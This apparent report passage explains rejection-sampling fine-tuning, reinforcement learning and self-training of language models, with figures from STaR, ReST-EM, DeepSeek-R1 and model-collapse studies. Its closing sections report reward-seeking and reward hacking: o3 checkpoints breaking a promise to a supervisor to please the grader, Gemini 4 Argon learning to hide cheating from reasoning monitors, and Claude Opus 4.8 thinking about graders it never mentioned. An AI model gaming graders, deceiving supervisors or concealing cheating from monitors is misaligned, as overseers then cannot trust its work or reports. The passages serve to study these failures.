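Steps 2 to 4 are called rejection sampling, and steps 2 to 5 together are called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Some developers run the loop only once, as one stage of a longer training process.

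### Using the known answer as a hint

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early form of this loop to teach a small model, GPT-J, to reason in words. They had 9,741 multiple-choice questions about common sense, with the correct answers but no explanations. They showed the model ten worked examples and had it write its reasoning and an answer for each question. If the answer was right, they kept the reasoning as training text. They started each round of training from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

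This loop eventually stalls, because a problem with no correct attempt adds nothing to the training text. Zelikman and colleagues therefore went back to the failed problems, gave the model the correct answers and had it write reasoning that led to them, a step they called rationalization. One example they showed the model asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning is that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before they pay. They removed the marked answers from the problems before training, so the text looked as if the model had solved them unaided.

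These are the scores on the common-sense questions:

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 73.0% |

Hints made less difference on school mathematics, raising the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. They can also lead a model to justify a correct answer with faulty reasoning. When a Google DeepMind team tried rationalization in early experiments, it produced many more solutions like this, so the team left it out of its method.

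The model also needs some ability to start with. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop going even on addition.

### Repeating the loop

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to larger models and harder problems, using a method called ReST-EM. They had Google's PaLM 2 write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and, like Zelikman and colleagues, retrained from the original model each time.

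On mathematics, the larger of two PaLM 2 models gained 6.3 points and the smaller gained 5.9. Repeating the loop helped more than collecting more data in a single round. A model scored 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. But on programming, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were so few programming problems.

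Singh and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 mathematics problems and another copy on the model's own solutions to the same problems, with one solution per problem in each case. The second copy did better. They think this may be because the model's solutions are closer to the way it already writes. If so, developers may have reason to use a model's own outputs even when good human examples exist.

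### How many attempts a problem needs

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. So a model that usually fails a problem can still produce a usable solution in nearly every set of 16 attempts. With a 1% success rate, the chance falls to 15%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 attempts.

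The model has little left to learn from very easy problems. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Giving every problem the same number of attempts also tilts the training data towards easy problems, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out. In 16 attempts, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 14 correct answers on average, and one with a 20% success rate yields about three. Singh and colleagues' limit of ten solutions per problem reduces this effect. With 32 attempts, the two problems would yield about 29 and six correct answers, but the limit cuts the 29 to ten. A developer can also make more attempts at the hard problems.

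### The link to reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning maximises the expected log-probability of the answers that pass:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is a problem and y is an answer sampled from the current model. The reward r is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes that answer. A failed answer contributes nothing because its reward is 0. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient:

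∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log p_θ(y | x) ]

Reinforcement learning has a different goal, which is to raise the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is simply the chance of passing:

R(θ) = Σ p_θ(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y

Because ∇p equals p · ∇log p, the gradient of R is

∇R = Σ p_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log p_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log p_θ(y | x) ]

This is the same expression as before, and it is the simplest form of a policy gradient. If the current version of the model generated the answers, a step of fine-tuning on the correct ones is also a step of reinforcement learning.

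After that first step, reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers as the weights change, whereas rejection sampling usually takes many steps on one batch of answers from an increasingly outdated version of the model. Rejection sampling is easier to run at scale because the developer can finish generating the answers before training starts.

Most reinforcement learning also makes failed answers less likely. GRPO, the method that GEPA's developers used for comparison, generates a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

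A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Correct answers score higher when they are rarer, so if only one of the 16 is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every answer's reward equals the mean and the problem has no effect on training.

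Pushing failures down seems to add less than one might expect. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a small mathematics model in several ways and averaged its scores on three benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3 |
| Rejection sampling, corrected for outdated answers | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 56.3 |

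Rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 rounds, but GRPO later overtook it. By then, training only on successes had made the model's answers much less varied. Xiong and colleagues also found that in a simpler form of reinforcement learning, training on problems where every attempt failed made the model significantly worse. This is plausible, since penalizing one wrong answer does little to show which of the many other answers is right. GRPO automatically ignores problems where every attempt failed, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over the simpler method to this.

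The methods ranked similarly on a second model, from the Llama family, which scored 25.9 with plain rejection sampling and 28.4 with GRPO. All of these tests used math problems and fairly small models.

### What a small grading error does

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the grader passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes all 200 correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. One in six of the 240 answers kept for training is therefore wrong, even though the grader rejects 95% of wrong answers.

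On harder problems, the same grader does much worse. If only 2% of answers are correct, 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones pass, so 29% of the kept data is correct. A developer who checks a grader only on moderately difficult problems could badly overestimate how well it will work on the hardest ones.

The same arithmetic applies to reasoning. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at multiple-choice questions with five options, reasoning soundly on 200 and guessing on the other 800, about 160 of the guesses will be right. The filter would keep those along with the 200 sound answers, so only 56% of the kept answers would contain sound reasoning, although all of them are correct. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied answers increased the share of correct answers that came with bad reasoning.

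### Kinds of filter

If a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it. The program must recognize equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used algebra software for this when it filtered mathematical answers. The comparison takes very little computation but checks only the final answer.

**Program tests.** Code has to run and give the right results on a set of test cases. Weak tests let wrong programs through, so much of the work is making good tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of a paper on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, describes how the company made tests for 7,655 programming contest problems. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek removed any test case that a known correct solution failed, then selected sets of tests that caught known incorrect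 solutions.

**Proof checkers.** Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, so the only remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the problem people had in mind. But this method takes preparation. Zelikman and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned from its own Lean proofs but needed every problem translated into Lean and a model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

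**Rubrics and model judges.** No program can decide whether a business report is good, so a developer can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a judge model score each answer against it. A judge can also use a reference answer. For some of the reasoning problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, the judge read the question, the reference answer and the new answer, explained its assessment and then marked the new answer correct or incorrect.

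An agent may need to be judged on how it worked as well as on its result. *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which describes a research agent for images and videos, uses one judge to compare the final answer with the reference. A second judge checks that the trace includes at least one useful tool call, agrees with what the tools returned and has no pointless repetition. A travel agent that approved the right hotel without looking up the price would pass the first judge but fail the second.

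Some filters need no reference answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) has the model attempt each question four times and favours questions on which the kept answers agree. Agreement makes a lucky guess less likely, but the model can still make the same mistake four times.

In **AI feedback on written principles**, a model judges answers against general rules of conduct, such as being honest or refusing to help with violence. Anthropic's version is called Constitutional AI. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's preferences between answers. The reward model then scores new answers with much less computation than a full written assessment would take.

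DeepSeek used a similar approach to make its model more helpful. According to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, a model compared two answers to each request four times, with their order randomised in case the model favoured whichever came first. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a reward model on them. For safety, it trained another reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

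Developers often combine these filters. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, explains why. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can spell out. Reward models that output a score are more consistent than models that write out an assessment, but easier to exploit.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a good example because DeepSeek published so much about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls R1's recipe the clearest documented one for a reasoning model and reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed it.

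DeepSeek started with a base model that had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. It applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, using rules to check each answer and its format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, up from 15.6%.

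R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The company therefore used R1-Zero's outputs as raw material for a new model:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems and had R1-Zero answer each several times. It kept answers that were correct and readable.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on this data produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
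3. Reinforcement learning, again with 16 answers per question, turned Dev1 into Dev2. A small extra reward encouraged the model to stay in one language.
4. DeepSeek sampled several answers from Dev2 for each of a large set of reasoning problems and kept only the correct ones. It also removed answers with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in their reasoning. This gave about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuning on the combined set produced Dev3.
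5. A last round of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and general requests, produced R1.

The table shows how three scores changed. Polyglot is the programming benchmark used in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model to judge answers to general requests.

| Checkpoint | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Polyglot | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
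| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten R1-Zero answers | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

The large fine-tuning stage, from Dev2 to Dev3, raised the Polyglot score by 19 points, but Guo and colleagues credit that gain to the software engineering and general data in the mix, some of which came from an earlier model's training set. The AIME score rose by four points, little more than one problem on a test of 30. It is therefore hard to tell how much the model gained from its own filtered answers.

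Most of R1's skill at mathematics seems to come from reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero had nearly all of it before any fine-tuning. The filtered outputs mainly helped DeepSeek transfer that skill to a model whose writing was readable and that was useful for other work.

The last stage of R1's training shows how much the choice of filter matters. Guo and colleagues found that training for too long against the helpfulness reward model could lead to reward hacking, so they used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. For reasoning problems, they used rules instead of reward models because rules were more reliable. The judge that chose between pairs of answers used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general requests. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that stage, and some of the gain may come from the similarity between the judge and the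 benchmark.

### What changed in 2026

Developers still alternate between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful runs from early reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* puts a round of rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to produce a large amount of good reasoning. The partly trained model makes four attempts per question, and filtering leaves about a million examples. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples before the second round of reinforcement learning.

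Much more of the data now comes from agents. For *GLM-5*, Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments based on real software engineering problems, along with command-line and search tasks. The company used reinforcement learning and rejection sampling to improve the traces in its fine-tuning data.

A long trace can succeed overall and still contain mistakes, so keeping or discarding it whole is rather crude. Z.ai keeps the mistakes in the text but excludes them from the training objective. If the travel agent enters a date in the wrong order, reads the error message and corrects the date, the model is trained to write the correction but not the wrong date, which it still reads as context.

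Z.ai also selects problems by difficulty. For reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, it looked for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. This excludes problems that are too easy for the model to learn much from, and probably also many with faulty reference answers, since no model can reliably match a wrong answer. The model attempts each remaining problem 32 times, so if its success rate on a problem is 5%, it has an 81% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

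*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes a bigger change to R1's recipe. DeepSeek first trains specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then uses more than ten specialists as teachers for a single student model, whereas R1's recipe would have trained one model on a mixture of tasks. The student writes an answer, and the relevant teacher computes its own probability for each possible token at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

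On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own outputs, but it keeps the failures. A pass or fail gives only one piece of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, while a teacher model gives feedback on every token, so even a wrong answer can be useful. *GLM-5* describes a similar final stage, in which checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers to help the final model recover skills it lost during training.

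DeepSeek-V4 also scores its own outputs against rubrics when a task has no checkable answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this needs very little human annotation, but it makes the training depend on the model's own judgments.

### When the answers come from another model

Many projects apply the same method to a stronger model's outputs. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three harnesses. The developers kept the 40,820 successful traces, about a quarter of all attempts if it tried each task once per harness, and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. This is distillation, because the model being trained did not produce the examples.

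If a stronger model is available, distillation may well be the better choice. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. Self-training matters most to companies that already have the strongest model, because they have no stronger one to distill from.

R1 falls somewhere in between. R1-Zero and Dev2 wrote most of the reasoning data, but DeepSeek-V3 polished some of it and judged some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the test generators. So one company's family of models improved using its own outputs.

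### Who chooses the problems and releases the model

People still make most of the important decisions. According to Singh and colleagues, before their method can be applied to a new kind of task, somebody has to collect the problems, and the developer needs a reward function, either designed by hand or learned. Z.ai had outside annotation companies help write mathematics and science problems. It also included answers by human experts as examples of good style, because training only on model-written text tends to make answers wordy and formulaic.

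Models increasingly do the routine work in this design, such as writing tests, judging answers and rewriting explanations, but engineers choose which model judges what, how many attempts to make and when to stop. Gao and colleagues distinguish such pipelines from fully self-evolving agents because engineers curate the data and schedule the updates.

The developer also decides which checkpoints to continue from and which to release. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, so an automatic rule that kept only improvements in mathematics would have rejected it. DeepSeek continued from it because users would find its reasoning easier to follow, and the next stage recovered most of the loss. The company released R1-Zero, R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and used Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 only as intermediate steps.

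## What limits a model that trains on its own outputs?

A model that trains on its own answers needs another source of new information. Suppose the travel company fine-tuned the agent on every run, right or wrong. If 70% of the runs leave out Lisbon's city tax, the new checkpoint will also leave it out about 70% of the time. Filtering the runs changes this only because the grader checks them against the correct price.

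A grader can get that knowledge from people or from a tool such as a compiler. It can also get it from the model itself, if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. The model would be by far the cheapest source, so many researchers have studied how much a model can learn from its own judgement.

### Recognising a good answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a precise definition. Let Acc_gen be the chance that a single answer from the model is correct. Let Acc_ver(n) be the chance that an answer is correct if a checker picks it from n of the model's answers. There is a generation-verification gap if

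Acc_ver(n) > Acc_gen

The checker can be very simple. The paper used majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, and found a positive gap on three test sets.

Voting works only when the model's most common answer is already correct. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time, so training on the majority answer improves the model. If it gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse. If most of the travel agent's runs omit the city tax, a vote will pick the price without it.

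When the researchers rewarded the model for matching the vote among its own answers, it at first improved about as much as it did when rewarded for matching the true answers. In long runs, its performance suddenly collapsed because it learned to give the same answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect some gap between producing answers and evaluating them. A model's most likely answer to a question can be extremely hard to compute, while the probability it assigns to a given answer is easy to compute. The paper treats self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training moves the model towards answers to which it already assigns high probability. This can make a model much more reliable, but it adds no facts.

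*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap for several families of models. Each model checked its own outputs, and the researchers filtered or reweighted the outputs based on those checks, then trained the model on the result. One version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, so larger models had more to gain. But there was little or no gap on factual questions, which makes sense because a model that gives the wrong birth year for a minor poet has no second record to check it against. Repeating the process also stopped helping after two or three rounds.

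*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that models can check their own answers effectively if they sample and compare enough of them. It also reviews known weaknesses, including the particular trouble models have spotting facts they invented. Outside information or a hint about where the error is can fix this. For the travel agent, checking the hotel's invoice once would probably help more than taking a vote among a hundred of its own answers.

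### Model collapse

Repeated self-training without a filter can ruin a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

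The rare material goes first. If 1% of documents mention some topic, a sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained only on that sample may never write about the topic, so it can't appear in the next sample either. Common material survives longer, but each generation also adds its own errors, and the next one learns them as if they were facts. (Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which training on something new overwrites old abilities.)

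In the harshest version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, model outputs replaced all the original training text in each generation. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text, the model got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing the data is unrealistic, because developers usually add synthetic text to what they already have. They worked out both cases for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by

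1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The paper's experiments with small language models and image models showed the same pattern.

Filtering also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found that selecting the better outputs prevented collapse in a mathematical task and in news summaries, even with an imperfect selector. DeepSeek and the other developers in the previous section filter the outputs and also mix them with other data. Model collapse is a good reason to keep real data and a good grader, but it doesn't show that training on synthetic text must fail.

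### How a correct method disappears

A filter that removes only wrong answers can still lose something useful. Suppose the travel agent usually prices a three-stop trip as a whole, but in 5% of its runs it prices each leg separately. Both methods are correct. If the developer samples four runs, the chance that none of them uses the rarer method is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

In that case, training makes the common method more likely and the rare one less likely, even though the rare one never failed. With 16 runs, the chance of missing the rare method is still 44%. A large set of similar trips reduces this problem, because the rare method will turn up on some of them and what the model learns there may carry over to the others.

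The rare method disappears faster if it passes slightly less often than the common one. If the rare method passes 60% of the time and the common one 70%, training on the passing runs multiplies the ratio of rare to common by 6/7 each round. After ten rounds, the rare method has fallen from 5% of runs to about 1%. That is a loss if it is the only method that works for some trips, such as those with hotels in different currencies.

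*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a mathematical study of what it calls "strategy collapse", describes reinforcement learning in similar terms. It groups a model's solutions by strategy and derives an equation for how common each solution becomes. The equation resembles the one biologists use for competing species. Solutions that do better than the average for their group spread, and the others die out.

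### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

When the models had one attempt per problem, the trained models did clearly better, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model and its trained version each had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The original model solved every problem the trained version solved, plus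 four others.

An invented test with two problems shows how both results can be true:

| Model | Success rate per attempt, problem A | Success rate per attempt, problem B | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training more than quadrupled this model's success rate on a single attempt, but it also removed the model's only way of solving problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Distillation from a stronger model did add new solutions.

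In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied by questioning what pass@k measures. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of the original models' successes after many attempts could well be luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On AIME, the trained model then stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts. This doesn't settle the matter, since the checking model can make mistakes, and Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most of those cases.

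The other main reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in areas including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles nearly every time, even though the original model had failed them on every attempt. But on some mathematics benchmarks where the original model was already strong, the trained model did worse than the original when both had 128 attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

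Theoretical work helps explain why both can happen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a simulated model that was essentially a table of possible answers with a probability for each. A trait that no answer displayed could not become more common, however well it would have scored. In a table, though, raising one answer's probability does not make an answer with a different method more likely. A neural network shares its weights across all its answers, so rewarding two separate skills can make it more likely to combine them in a way it has never produced.

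The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found holds for a given set of problems and a modest amount of training, but it can rise. Training on easier problems that lead up to a hard one may get a model to a first success, which reinforcement learning can then build on, though a person or a system still has to supply the easier problems.

### Doing without outside data or judges

Several projects have tried to have the model supply them, or to have it do the grading.

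In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each request, score them out of five, and train on pairs of its best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over successive rounds. The model also became somewhat better at judging answers. It was first trained on thousands of human-written examples, including some that showed how to score answers, and another model helped write the new requests.

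The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Model judges like AlpacaEval's often pick the longer answer, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), reported that gains from this kind of training level off quickly because the model's judging improves less than its answers do. It added a step that trains the judge as well.

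If the model also chooses what counts as good, the results can be very strange. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked Qwen3.5-2B to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria, and used the rating as the reward. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself or about moral dilemmas. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed to have human feelings, one group wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another model wrote that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". This was a toy experiment on a very small model, but a reward that depends on nothing outside the model does not steer training toward any particular outcome.

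*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept an outside judge but removed the training problems. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes small programming tasks, and as solver, it tries to answer them. In some tasks the solver has to predict a program's output, in others it has to find an input that would give a certain output, and in the rest it writes the program from examples. Ordinary software runs the code and checks the answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, s:

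reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver succeeds on one attempt in eight, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875. The reward is zero for a task that the solver always or never solves, which pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model on mathematics and programming benchmarks by 10.2 points. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The name is slightly misleading, because the system still relied on a model trained on a huge amount of human text, three types of task designed by people, and a Python interpreter that always gives the correct result of running a program. The interpreter matters most here, and most of a travel agent's work has no equivalent.

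*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter too. A "challenger" writes mathematics problems and a "solver" answers each several times, with the majority answer standing in for the correct one. Both begin as copies of the same model. If a share p of the solver's answers match the majority, the main part of the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

This is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 on general reasoning.

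But the challenger is rewarded most for the problems on which a vote is least reliable. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the majority answers and found that the answers' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. With more rounds, the models' scores went down again. Larger models' scores also declined, but later.

The two systems are similar apart from the checker. A Python interpreter is equally accurate in every round, while a majority vote becomes less accurate as the problems get harder. This supports the idea that a model can invent much of its own practice material if a reliable checker marks its answers, so the checker's accuracy limits how far the model can improve.

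### What else the reward selects

Even a reliable grader rewards traits its designer did not intend to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with reward, divided by the average reward.

Suppose 20% of the travel agent's runs quote the policy by section number. Quoting doesn't make the decisions more accurate, but a model judge passes 60% of the runs that do it and 50% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 120 with a quotation pass and 400 without. The covariance between quoting and passing is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016, and dividing by the average reward of 0.52 gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points in the share of runs that quote the policy. If the developer trains on the passing runs, about 23% of the next model's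 runs will quote it. If the pass rates stay the same for ten rounds, the share reaches 61%.

This habit is harmless, but trying to work out what the grader rewards could spread in the same way. That is more worrying because it helps on almost every task. It can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the grader was meant to measure.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. A model that acts to please its grader usually behaves the same as one that acts to help the user. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing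 the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
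|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the belief about finishing did not make it more dishonest. Its honesty depended almost entirely on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a broader set of 14 coding tests on style choices such as single or double quotation marks, the model also followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

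To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The results cover only coding-related tasks, and the o3 checkpoints are not the version that OpenAI released. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, showed a similar effect. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points to 86.

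*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for such changes. It splits the change in a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Guessing the grader's criteria can earn rewards everywhere, whereas a trick for one programming puzzle earns them only on that puzzle. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because *ProRL* suggests that models also gain new abilities through varied training.

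### Penalising the wrong thing

Penalising cheating also reinforces any behaviour that avoids the penalty, including concealed cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model lost reward for cheating only when it wrote about the cheating.

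Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As a rough calculation, if the model cheated 100 times at the start, it left 11 cases unmentioned. By the end, it cheated 126 times and left 46 unmentioned. Someone who relied on reading the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while missing about four times as many cases.

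This run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Google gives the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a passage of its safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it also avoids training directly against the monitors that read the reasoning. Such mistakes are easy to make, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several at Anthropic, though it notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading the model's reasoning. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues could read reasoning in which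 o3's checkpoints openly discussed their graders. Written reasoning is never a complete record, though. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader it never mentioned.

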